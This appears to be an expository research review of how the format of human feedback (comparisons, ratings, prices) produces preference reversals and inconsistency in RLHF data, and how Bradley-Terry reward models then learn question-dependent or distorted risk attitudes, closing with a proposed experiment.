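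It is hard to say how much of the human disagreement comes from the format, because 13 people did the rating and 13 other people did the comparing, so 59.4% is not the size of the format effect. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often a fourth rater agreed with the other three when all of them made comparisons. They gave half a point when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. Scoring the agreement between ratings and comparisons in the same way gives 63.1%. Changing both the format and the people therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing only the people. The two numbers aren't perfectly comparable, since a panel of three should be steadier than a single rater, and the format may well add some disagreement.

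The results for AI raters don't have this problem, because the same model answered both ways. GPT-4 was inconsistent 50% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-3.5-Turbo. In another check, raters saw two answers side by side and scored each from 1 to 7. These scores disagreed with the scores for single answers 58% of the time, although both formats used the same scale. Seeing the alternative may therefore matter as much as the kind of response the rater gives.

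Raters' explanations are consistent with this. In one example, people comparing two answers liked one because it was dense and found the other dull, while people rating the answers marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Disagreements were also more common when the two answers were close in quality, where a small change in what a rater focuses on can change which answer they prefer.

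Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments on gambles had an advantage over this design because they predicted which way people would reverse. Reversals mostly in that direction are hard to explain by carelessness alone. Here, "first answer" and "second answer" are arbitrary labels, so reversals in the two directions should be about equally common whether they come from noise or from a real difference between the formats. A better test would pair answers that differ in a known way, such as a cautious recommendation and a bold one.

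Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the feedback format affects the finished system. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. Human raters judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, once by direct comparison and once by separate ratings. The table shows how much higher Alpaca's win rate was with each reward model than with a randomly chosen answer.

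| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

They conclude that an evaluation favours the system trained in the same format, but the evidence mainly supports this for comparisons. Training on comparisons had a clear advantage when people compared outputs, but training on ratings led by only 0.7 points when people rated them, or about four instructions out of 553. A safer reading is that the advantage of training on comparisons disappeared when the evaluation used ratings. This still matters to a developer, who could conclude either that comparisons are much better training data or that the choice makes no difference, depending on whether the final test uses comparisons or ratings.

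### The same rater, asked again

Different people can disagree for good reasons, so it helps to look at one person judging the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position* with two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people score a chatbot's replies during a conversation, and PluriHarms, in which they score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100.

They looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored. A language model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings got similar lists. Pairs counted as similar if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called the rater inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

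Both percentages need careful interpretation. For PRISM, a robustness check using the same threshold on a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs gives an inconsistency rate of 54.9%. That is closer to the median rater's rate of 56.4% on their own pairs. The rate for PRISM could therefore be anywhere from a fifth to over a half, depending on which pairs one counts.

The 673 PluriHarms observations come from 100 people and only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues expected four of the pairs to get different scores. In one of those four, the first question is about how a school records grades and the second is about which personal details it keeps. A rater who scores the second question as more harmful is paying attention, but a gap of 15 points still counts towards the 35.7%.

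The other three pairs are better evidence because each contains the same request in different words. The scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it. The wording mattered much less for a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, where only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and someone else might see a real difference between the two reactor prompts.

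#### Why the scores moved

PRISM also contains exact repeats, in which one person scored the same reply by the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points and sorted them by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real opinion | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
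| Constructed preference: the rater forms an opinion on the spot | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact: the rater misreads or misunderstands the task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when a survey later repeated a political question. They seemed to have no view and to be answering out of politeness.

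Sorting the cases means judging what a rater was thinking, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, largely because they couldn't think of a reason to prefer one score to another. PRISM's raters may have had one, since they score replies as part of a whole conversation and an identical greeting could have appeared in different contexts. The 44 cases are all inconsistent ones, so they can't show how common each cause is among ratings in general.

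Inattention is a simpler explanation for much of this. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that they vary with wording and content in a way that carelessness wouldn't produce. Another objection is that developers could handle all the inconsistencies with a better statistical model of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues partly accept this, agreeing that if somebody picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it makes sense to treat that as a weak preference and learn from it. But no noise model can recover a preference from someone who doesn't have one, and a model trained on reactions to wording learns something the developer never wanted it to learn.

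#### Four checks, and one that is missing

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four ways to find unreliable answers before training on them.

| Check | What changes between the two answers | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal consistency | Only the occasion | No real opinion |
| Framing consistency | The wording of an equivalent item | An opinion formed on the spot |
| Order consistency | Which response comes first | Shortcuts or a careless reading |
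| Cross-item consistency | The item, within one kind of value | No settled position on that value |

For the first three, the score is the share of items on which the rater's two answers match or fall within some tolerance, such as 15 points. Cross-item consistency is the correlation between a rater's answers to related items. The cheapest version repeats 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. If a task has 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to the $5,000 cost.

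The checks can't detect a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" while others take it to mean "kind", because that rater's answers are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore also recommend interviews and comparisons between groups of raters.

None of the four checks changes the form of the answer, either. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants could have passed a temporal check on their prices and another on their choices, yet still priced one option higher and chosen the other. To catch such reversals, a developer would need to collect both a choice and a rating or price from the same person for the same items.

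#### Who is left after the filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency, which doesn't involve repeated or equivalent items at all. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / average variance of the rater's scores for random sets of prompts of the same size.

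A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across a random mix of prompts. The rater may have no stable view of the theme, or may distinguish carefully between mild and serious cases of, say, invading someone's privacy, but the ratio doesn't show which.

They split the raters at the median for consistency. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, so the two halves also differ in strictness. They then simulated a small labelling project, repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and calling it harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Using only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some verdicts would change with either half, as expected for borderline prompts and panels of five.

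The result shows that removing the less consistent raters also makes the panel stricter, which a developer may not notice. Ghafouri and colleagues note that it is still an open question whether the filtered data would train a better reward model.

### What a price adds

Whitfill and Slocum have a different complaint about comparisons. Even a perfectly consistent rater, they argue, doesn't tell the developer enough by picking winners.

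Their proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts, with each model giving the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree on which answer is better in each case but disagree on which prompt matters more, so one prefers the first model overall and the other prefers the second. Because their comparisons are identical, any training method that uses only those comparisons must choose the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong model for one of them.

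More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because they don't measure how much each improvement matters relative to the others. Bradley-Terry scores don't measure this either, because raters can choose a spelling correction as reliably as a medical one.

Whitfill and Slocum asked for hypothetical prices. Five labelers ranked the two responses in each pair, then stated the most they would pay for the better one. For some of the data, they stated values relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in dollars. The labelers estimated that adding a price made each judgement take roughly 6% to 10% longer. Only one person priced each response pair in the training data. On a small separate set, the labelers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

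Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the prices and another on the comparisons, and checked how well each model's score differences matched prices that neither model had seen. The model trained on prices had a 55.92% lower mean squared error.

This comparison favours the model trained on prices, because the test measures squared error in predicting prices. That model was trained to minimize this error, while the other was trained only to predict which output labelers preferred. A model can also reduce its squared error by getting the typical size of the prices right, even if it is poor at predicting which improvements are worth the most. The result is good evidence that a model can learn something about stated prices that it doesn't get from comparisons, but not that prices are closer to what the labelers value.

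Whitfill and Slocum's labeling procedure couldn't reveal a preference reversal, where prices favor one response and choices favor the other. Labelers picked the better response first and then priced the improvement over the other one, so the price depended on the choice and couldn't contradict it. To look for reversals, Whitfill and Slocum would have needed a separate price for each response, preferably with some time between the pricing and the choice, as in the classic experiments.

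Another of their experiments comes closer. Labelers ranked and priced responses to three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall, given that the models differed only on those prompts. Training on prices picked the model they preferred in 90% of 401 cases, and training on comparisons did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. The prices seem to predict a later choice between sets of answers, at least for the people who gave them. Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in pilots and expanded this one after promising results, so the true advantage of prices may be smaller.

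The advantage was uneven in a full training run on the real data. The model trained on prices favoured the right response about as often as the other model (51.6% against 51.1%), but did better when the pairs were weighted by price (56.7% against 52.8%). It did worse on pairs that differed mainly in style. We would hope to see this pattern if the prices reflect importance. But none of the experiments asked labelers to price answers with uncertain consequences, and the work on gambles gives most reason to distrust prices in those cases.

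### Moving raters towards the model

If raters' answers don't fit the assumptions of the training method, a developer can change the method or try to change the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the second approach in three human studies and two follow-ups, reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025; latest version 2026).

Participants learned a simple game in which a vehicle drives across a grid. Each move costs a point, a coin earns one, and reaching the goal earns 50. They then compared pairs of short paths. The researchers wanted them to follow one of two rules:

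- Partial return is the number of points collected along the path. This is the usual assumption in RLHF for tasks with many steps.
- Regret is the number of points lost through bad decisions along the path. (It has nothing to do with the regret theory of choice between gambles.)

The regret of a path is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its moves, where V*(s) is the best expected score from position s and Q*(s, a) is the best expected score after making move a there. A path with no mistakes therefore has zero regret.

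Suppose the vehicle is five moves from the goal. One path takes three moves away from it and picks up two coins, for a partial return of −1. Another takes three moves towards it, for −3. The first path has the higher partial return, but it ends eight moves from the goal. If the vehicle collects no more coins, its final score can be at most 41 after the first path and 45 after the second. The second path therefore has lower regret.

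The researchers tried displaying each path's partial return or regret beside it, training people to calculate one of the two, and changing the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage regret, they asked which path reflected better decision-making. The table gives the share of answers that matched the rule in each control group and in the group the researchers tried to influence.

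| What changed | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Question wording | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the numbers had the largest effect overall, but developers usually can't do this because they would need to know the reward function that the raters are supposed to reveal. Rewording the question is easy and moved answers about 10 percentage points towards partial return, but it didn't move them towards regret, which people already followed fairly well without help. The smaller studies had only nine or ten people per group, and the significance tests treat hundreds of answers from those few people as independent, so they probably make the results look more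 certain than they are.

#### Correcting the answer or making it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying values. That description is reasonable for their game, where they taught everyone the same points and could check whether a reward model recovered them. The model usually recovered them better when the researchers had nudged raters towards the rule that the training method assumed. The exception was training people on partial return in the original game. This made their answers more regular but led to worse results, because the pairs of paths didn't contain enough information for that method.

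The trained raters were no longer really reporting their preferences, though. Those trained on regret were asked which path had the "highest biggest possible final score", which a rater can work out correctly without caring about the answer. When raters were later asked how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7, those trained on regret averaged 6.3 and those trained on partial return averaged 4.2. Both groups followed their rules equally closely, so the consistency of their answers is weak evidence of whether they endorsed them.

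Training like this corrects a measurement when the rater and the developer already agree on what counts, and the rater only needs to report it in a form the method can use. Outside a game, the developer usually doesn't know what the rater values and has no table of points to check the result against. The rater's answers then partly reflect the rule they were taught, even if they only half accept it.

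Risk makes the problem harder. In one follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that carry the vehicle to a random other tunnel. Entering one can be a good decision with an unlucky result, so a rater can judge either the decision or where the vehicle ended up. Regret scores only the decision. A third rule, the change in expected return, adds the points collected to the change in the vehicle's prospects, so bad luck counts against the path. With ten people per group, neither of two reworded questions moved answers significantly towards the rule it was meant to encourage. The wording intended for the third rule, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved them towards regret instead.

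Both rules use expected scores, so they are risk-neutral in points. Someone who dislikes gambling might prefer the slow road over a tunnel with a slightly better average, and that choice would be an error under either rule. Successful training would make this person's answers more consistent by removing the risk attitude that a developer might have wanted to learn.

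## What does a reward model learn from answers that depend on the question?

A person choosing between a safe bet and a long shot can pick one and still put a higher price on the other. A reward model that gives each gamble one score can't learn this preference reversal, because the scores put the two bets in the same order, or tie them, whatever question the raters were answering. The model therefore learns whichever preference its training format elicited.

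This follows from the form of the model, so more data or a bigger network doesn't help. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn, in general terms, that reward models may learn artifacts of the annotation process instead of values, and they cite reversals as evidence that people construct preferences when asked. It is harder to say how much damage this does when outcomes are uncertain, because nearly all the evidence comes from arithmetic, simulations and data without gambles.

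### From two formats to two policies

As a made-up example, suppose 100 raters judge the same two bets as before, a 94% chance of $4.75 and a 21% chance of $21.25. In a direct choice, 70 take the safe bet. When the same raters price each bet separately, 75 put the higher price on the long shot. Those counts add up to 145, so at least 45 raters must have reversed, choosing the safe bet but pricing the long shot higher.

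One developer trains a reward model on the raters' choices. Under Bradley-Terry, the safe bet scores higher than the long shot by ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. A second developer trains on the prices, counting the bet each rater priced higher as the winner, and the long shot scores higher by ln(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. A third developer mixes the two datasets in equal parts. The safe bet wins 47.5% of the mixed comparisons, so the long shot scores higher by about 0.10.

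Each developer then trains a chatbot to recommend one of the bets. The chatbot starts out recommending each half the time. Training penalizes it for moving away from this, by a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved. The best policy under this penalty has a simple form, which follows from the link between scores and policies that Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) use in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*:

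new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × exp(score of x / β).

The table shows how often each chatbot would recommend the safe bet.

| Training data | Score gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 0.85 towards the safe bet | 70% | Over 99.9% | Always |
| Prices | 1.10 towards the long shot | 25% | Under 0.1% | Never |
| Equal mix | 0.10 towards the long shot | 47.5% | 27% | Never |

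The first two chatbots give opposite advice, although both developers asked the same people and fitted their models correctly. With a weak penalty, each chatbot gives its own advice almost every time, so its behaviour does not show that the raters were divided.

A developer could instead train the reward model on the amounts, using squared error. With enough data, each bet's score then approaches its average price. Based on Loomes and Pogrebna's averages, a model trained on the values people named directly would score the long shot £9.45 above the safe bet, while one trained on the values estimated from their repeated choices would score the safe bet £1.63 above the long shot.

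### Mixing the formats

The score gap of 0.10 describes neither format, because the raters had clear majorities in opposite directions. Raters who were almost indifferent in both formats could produce the same gap, so someone who looked only at the mixed model couldn't tell the two cases apart.

Mixing choices and prices also makes the result depend on how the developer splits the annotation budget between them. The safe bet wins the pooled vote only if choices make up more than five-ninths (about 56%) of the data. A developer who bought a few more choices and a few fewer prices would get a chatbot with the opposite attitude to risk, at least when the penalty is weak.

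In practice, the gap might be larger than 0.10. The calculation assumes that the model has many answers about one pair and can fit them exactly, but a real network often trains on each pair only once and has to generalize from similar pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave similar score gaps to pairs on which raters disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even when the models had trained on every rater's label. A network trained on mixed formats might therefore score one bet much higher than the other, and the calculation can't predict which.

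*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects raters' answers but isn't part of the model's input. The rater's identity is one example, and the way the question is asked would be another. The researchers studied a real case in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters picked the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both.

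They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. For each prompt, they checked whether the reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one. They also checked how often its scores matched raters' judgments about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Training data | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
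|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness answers | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness answers | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model scored between the other two on both tests, much as in the invented example. The comparison is inexact because choices and prices for the two bets are supposed to measure the same thing, while helpfulness and harmlessness are different qualities, and a response can easily have one without the other.

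Siththaranjan and colleagues also suggest a way to detect the problem. They give each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number, then measure how much of the total variation comes from differences between responses. In one version of the method, that share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined. A similar drop after pooling choices and prices would be a warning sign.

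Their remedy is to score each response by the low end of its reward distribution. One version cut the rate of preferring harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4%, but the remedy is less suitable for gambles. If people's choices between gambles conflict with the prices they put on them mostly when long shots are involved, long shots will probably have the widest distributions, and the remedy will give them low scores. The resulting policy would avoid long shots because raters' answers about them depended on the question, whether or not the raters dislike risk.

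### Giving the model the question

A model can reproduce the reversal if the question is part of its input. It can then give each bet two scores instead of one, the first for "Which would you rather play?" and the second for "What is the lowest price you would accept?" Language models that act as judges already work this way. The same network compares two responses or rates one, depending on its instructions.

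Judges of this kind don't always give matching answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of responses differed by only 0.19 points on a 10-point scale, and GPT-4.1-mini's differed by 0.36. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both models still picked winners in direct comparisons, but they often picked a different one when asked again. This looks more like a forced choice between near-equals than a firm reversal. The robot reward model in *TrustRoboReward* (2026) agreed better with people when it compared two items (a correlation of 0.55) than when it rated one (0.42). Neither result involves gambles or shows how often the two formats ranked a pair in opposite orders.

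A developer can also use training to remove the disagreement between scores and comparisons, which *TrustJudge* (2025) calls score-comparison inconsistency. The training method in *FairJudge* (2026) targets it directly. A judge earns 2 points if its comparison matches the order of the reference scores and nothing if it doesn't. This makes the judge consistent by fitting its comparisons to the scores. If the reference scores for gambles were the prices people gave them, the judge would learn to choose the bet with the higher price.

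A developer who keeps both orders must still decide how to score answers, because training a policy requires a score and the score now depends on the question. A chatbot trained on the comparison scores will recommend the safe bet, and one trained on the price scores will recommend the long shot. An agent that used both could lose money to the same money pump that Lichtenstein and Slovic tried on their students.

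### When the format follows the topic

A reward model can sometimes infer from the topic which question raters were asked, even when the question isn't in its input. Suppose a developer asks raters to compare pieces of medical advice but to put prices on investment advice, because each method seems natural for its topic. Raters favour the safer medical advice 70% of the time, but the safer investment only 25% of the time. A model trained on both datasets can learn to score safer options higher for medical advice and riskier options higher for investments.

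People may well be more careful with their health than with their savings, but the same data would appear if raters had one attitude to risk and the formats caused the whole difference. Adding a label for the format doesn't help, since every medical item has one label and every investment item has the other. The network can fit the data equally well by linking the difference to the topic, the format or some blend of the two. It may also be erratic on other topics. For example, it could favour bold advice about leaving a job to start a business merely because the advice mentions money.

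HH-RLHF has the same structure. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes the type of prompt and the rater's objective as perfectly correlated in the original data. Its experiments give reward models the objective as an input, then test them on prompts labelled under the objective not normally paired with them. The same test would work for formats. Raters could put prices on a small share of the medical advice. If they favoured the safer advice only 25% of the time there too, the format would be the likely cause. If they still favoured it 70% of the time, the likely cause would be the topic.

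A check for hidden context could miss this problem because it detects conflicting answers about similar items, and here all the similar items came with the same question.

### Hard comparisons look like close ones

Even a single format can mislead a reward model. Suppose the responses in two pairs differ equally in quality, but the difference is obvious in one pair and takes careful reading to see in the other. If 90% of raters pick the better response in the easy pair, Bradley-Terry gives a reward gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20. If only 60% do so in the hard pair, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The reward model learns that the first difference is more than five times as large as the second, although they are equal.

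Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". The model behind this distinction is

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought and β is the attention the comparison gets (not the penalty coefficient above). The default η covers everything that favours one option for other reasons, such as its position, its format or how much it stands out. Bradley-Terry assumes that β is always the same and η is zero. A 60% majority for A fits very different stories:

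| Explanation | Attention β | Difference Δ | Default η |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| A is much better, but few people notice | 0.18 | 2.20 | 0 |
| A is worse, but the question favours it | 1 | −0.50 | 0.91 |

Xing proves that comparisons alone are generally not enough to distinguish such explanations, no matter how many are collected. Even someone who knows that η is zero needs more labels when attention is low, roughly in proportion to 1/(β²Δ²). In the second row, finding out which response is better would take about 29 times as many labels as with full attention.

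#### How difficulty turns into a risk attitude

The strength of a preference matters most when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of a system that must choose between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. To decide, the system needs to know how much better good is than mediocre, and mediocre than catastrophic, as well as their order.

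The two gaps above show what can go wrong. Suppose a treatment either cures a patient or causes subtle harm, while doing nothing leaves the patient's condition unchanged. Suppose also that the cure would help as much as the harm would hurt. A policy that maximizes expected value should then recommend the treatment if it works more than half the time.

Suppose raters now judge descriptions of the outcomes. A cure is easy to recognize, so 90% prefer it to no change. The harm is easy to miss, so only 60% prefer no change to the harm. If the reward model scores harm at 0, it scores no change at 0.41 and a cure at 2.60. The trained policy recommends the treatment whenever 2.60 times the chance of a cure exceeds 0.41. That happens when the chance is above about 16%, so the policy would recommend a treatment that cures one patient in six and harms the other five.

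If the harm were obvious and the cure subtle, the same calculation would require an 84% chance of success. The policy would look reckless in one case and timid in the other, even though the raters valued the outcomes identically in both. Its apparent attitude to risk would come entirely from which outcomes are easy to notice.

#### How the other options change the order

Unequal difficulty can reverse the order of two gambles. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the training pairs are a random sample of all possible pairs, Bradley-Terry ranks options by their average share of wins against all the others, which voting theorists call the Borda count. This happens because fitting the model makes each option's predicted total wins match its actual total, and an option with a higher score always has more predicted wins.

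Suppose that 70% of raters choose the safe bet over the long shot, as before, and we then add two slightly worse copies of the long shot. The copies have the same 21% chance of paying out, but they pay $20.50 and $20 instead of $21.25. Nearly everyone can see that the original is better than the copies, but the copies are as hard to compare with the safe bet as the original is.

| Wins against | Safe bet | Original long shot |
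|---|---|---|
| The other of these two bets | 70% | 30% |
| The $20.50 copy | 71% | 98% |
| The $20 copy | 71% | 98% |
| Total | 212% | 226% |

The long shot now gets the higher score, although the safe bet wins all its comparisons by a clear majority. This happens without any rater changing their mind or naming a price. Adding worse copies of the safe bet instead would raise the safe bet's score. The model's risk attitude therefore depends partly on which gambles the developer happened to include.

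Xing constructs a similar example with three items and looks for signs of the problem in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers from different language models. The votes contain cycles that chance alone doesn't explain, so no single score for each model can match them all. Uneven attention could produce such cycles, but so could mixing voters with different tastes.

#### Correcting for the noise

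Several proposals let the noise vary. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives less weight to comparisons where cognitive biases are likely to distort judgement. Khorasani and colleagues learn a separate noise scale for each prompt from how strongly raters say they prefer the winner. In 400 comparisons judged by another reward model, a language model trained this way beat one trained by the standard version of the method 68% of the time.

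That is a sizeable improvement, but it doesn't show that the scale measures raters' uncertainty. Khorasani and colleagues say the scale may also reflect other errors in their models. They prove that a prompt's noise scale can't be identified from one comparison, and most prompts in their data have only one pair of responses. So they estimate the scale from features of the prompt and keep it between 0.5 and 2. That allows at most a fourfold difference between prompts, which is too little to correct the example of 2.20 and 0.41.

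Kaufmann and colleagues use response times, assuming that people answer faster when they have a stronger preference. They compare times only within groups, such as answers from one rater, because some people are generally slow. In tests with simulated response times, their method matched Bradley-Terry's performance using 61% to 83% of the data. As they acknowledge, response times also depend on how complex the task is, so a slow answer could mean that the difference between the options is small or that it is hard to see. Grouping the comparisons by complexity might help.

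None of these noise corrections can undo a preference reversal, because they multiply the gap between two options by a positive factor, which leaves their order unchanged. If the long shot ranks higher because people were asked for prices, the error is in η, and adjusting β only makes the model more or less confident in the wrong order.

### When the learner assumes the wrong risk attitude

So far, each gamble has had its own score. A reward model can instead score each possible outcome and combine those scores with the outcomes' probabilities, but this requires a rule for how raters feel about risk. Tung and colleagues tested what happens when that rule is wrong.

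Their simulated robot moves among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. It has seven possible actions: go forward, slow down, stop, turn left or right, or go forward to the left or right. For each scene and action, they ran 50 simulations and recorded the five features described earlier. The true reward for an outcome is a weighted sum of these:

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
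| Distance kept from pedestrians | 0.10 |
| How far pedestrians had to deviate | −0.20 |
| Progress towards the goal | 0.30 |
| Smoothness of the path | 0.05 |
| Number of collisions | −0.25 |

Three kinds of synthetic rater compared the actions. The first followed expected utility and averaged the reward over the 50 runs. The other two followed cumulative prospect theory, which gives extra weight to losses and rare events. One of them counted losses 2.25 times as much as gains, using parameter values that Tversky and Kahneman had estimated from people's choices. The other used exaggerated values and counted losses three times as much as gains.

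The exaggerated rater weights probabilities by w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.5). A 2% chance gets a weight of about 14%, so a rare collision counts as if it were about seven times as likely.

Tung and colleagues trained two learners on each rater's comparisons, both with the Bradley-Terry formula. One assumed expected utility and estimated only the five weights. The other assumed cumulative prospect theory and estimated the weights and the risk parameters together. They measured performance by action regret, which is how much value the simulated rater loses, by its own standards, when the learner picks the action in a new scene. (This is unrelated to regret theory and differs from the regret of a path in the driving game.)

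| Synthetic rater | Learner assuming expected utility | Learner assuming cumulative prospect theory |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Lower regret | Higher regret |
| Prospect theory, published values | Higher regret, even with more data | Lower regret, falling steadily with more data |
| Prospect theory, exaggerated values | Higher regret, even with more data | Lower regret, falling steadily with more data |

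The learner whose rule matched the raters' did best every time. When raters followed expected utility, the learner with extra risk parameters did worse because it had to learn from limited data that they were unnecessary. The simpler learner did worse when raters followed prospect theory, even with more comparisons.

A learner that takes probabilities at face value can't use a single collision penalty to match the exaggerated rater in both low-risk and high-risk scenes. The rater treats a 2% chance of a collision as 14%, which the learner can imitate by raising the penalty from 0.25 to about 1.73. But the rater treats a 50% chance as only 43%, so the raised penalty would be about eight times too large in such a scene. This calculation is rough because it ignores loss aversion and the curve of the value function.

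No humans took part, and each winning learner used the same formula as the rater it learned from, but people may follow neither formula. The simpler learner also assumed that value rises linearly with reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether an expected-utility learner with a curved utility function would have done better.

A learner can also have low regret without finding the right parameters. With only seven actions to choose from, two different sets of weights and risk parameters can easily lead to the same choice. Tung and colleagues suggest that the prospect-theory learner can separate what raters value from how they feel about risk, but they report regret, not how close the estimated parameters came to the true ones. The content of the comparisons determines whether they can separate values from attitudes to risk at all.

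The study also used only one format. If real raters had priced the robot's actions, a learner with risk parameters might have fitted a bias in the prices just as readily. Shubatt and Yang's participants seemed to overweight small chances when they answered in money and underweight them when they answered in probabilities. A prospect-theory learner would fit either dataset, but would infer opposite attitudes to risk from the two.

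### The missing experiment

No study seems to have trained reward models on people's judgements of the same gambles in two formats. There is plenty of data on people's choices, but none of the datasets described here includes prices for the same options. *SimBench* (2025) describes the choices13k dataset as having 14,568 choices between two gambles, with about 17 answers to each. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) used this dataset to train language models that predict what people choose. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) has a dataset of 1,000 choices in which the gambles are described in ordinary language without exact odds, which is closer to how a chatbot talks. In robotics, *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020) reports a study in which 50 people chose between building an efficient but unstable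 tower and a slower, stable one.

Other studies trained reward models on more than one kind of answer, but did not ask about gambles. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons to a dataset of chatbot responses that already had ratings, then compared models trained on matched amounts of each kind of feedback.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closest to testing this with their tunnels, which the vehicle leaves by a random exit. They learned a separate reward function from the answers to each wording of the question. The reward learned from "Which path do you prefer to start with?" led to near-optimal driving more often than the one learned from the neutral question, as long as the learner assumed the matching rule. The wording about better decision-making helped only with larger datasets. So the question can affect what a model learns when outcomes are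 partly random, although each group had only ten people. Every rater chose between two paths, and no one priced or rated a path on its own.

| Study | People judged gambles | Compared forms of answer | Trained reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomes and Pogrebna | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shubatt and Yang | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Partly | Wording only | Yes |
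| Tung and colleagues | No, simulated raters | No | Yes |

An experiment to fill this gap would change only the question and keep the people, gambles and network the same. About 200 people could each judge 30 of 100 pairs, each made up of a safe bet and a long shot with similar expected value. They would choose between the bets in one session and price each bet separately in another, several days apart and in random order. With 60 people per pair, an observed share of 70% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is easily small enough to distinguish it from 25%. A third session could ask for probability equivalents.

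The researchers would convert the prices into winners and losers, so that each format gives 6,000 comparisons and both models train with the same Bradley-Terry formula. Otherwise, a difference between the models could come from the training method. They should train each model several times from different random starts. They would also need a second round of choices from the same people. Two models trained on separate rounds of choices will differ somewhat because people don't always choose the same way twice, and the choice and price models would have to differ by more than that to show an effect of the question format.

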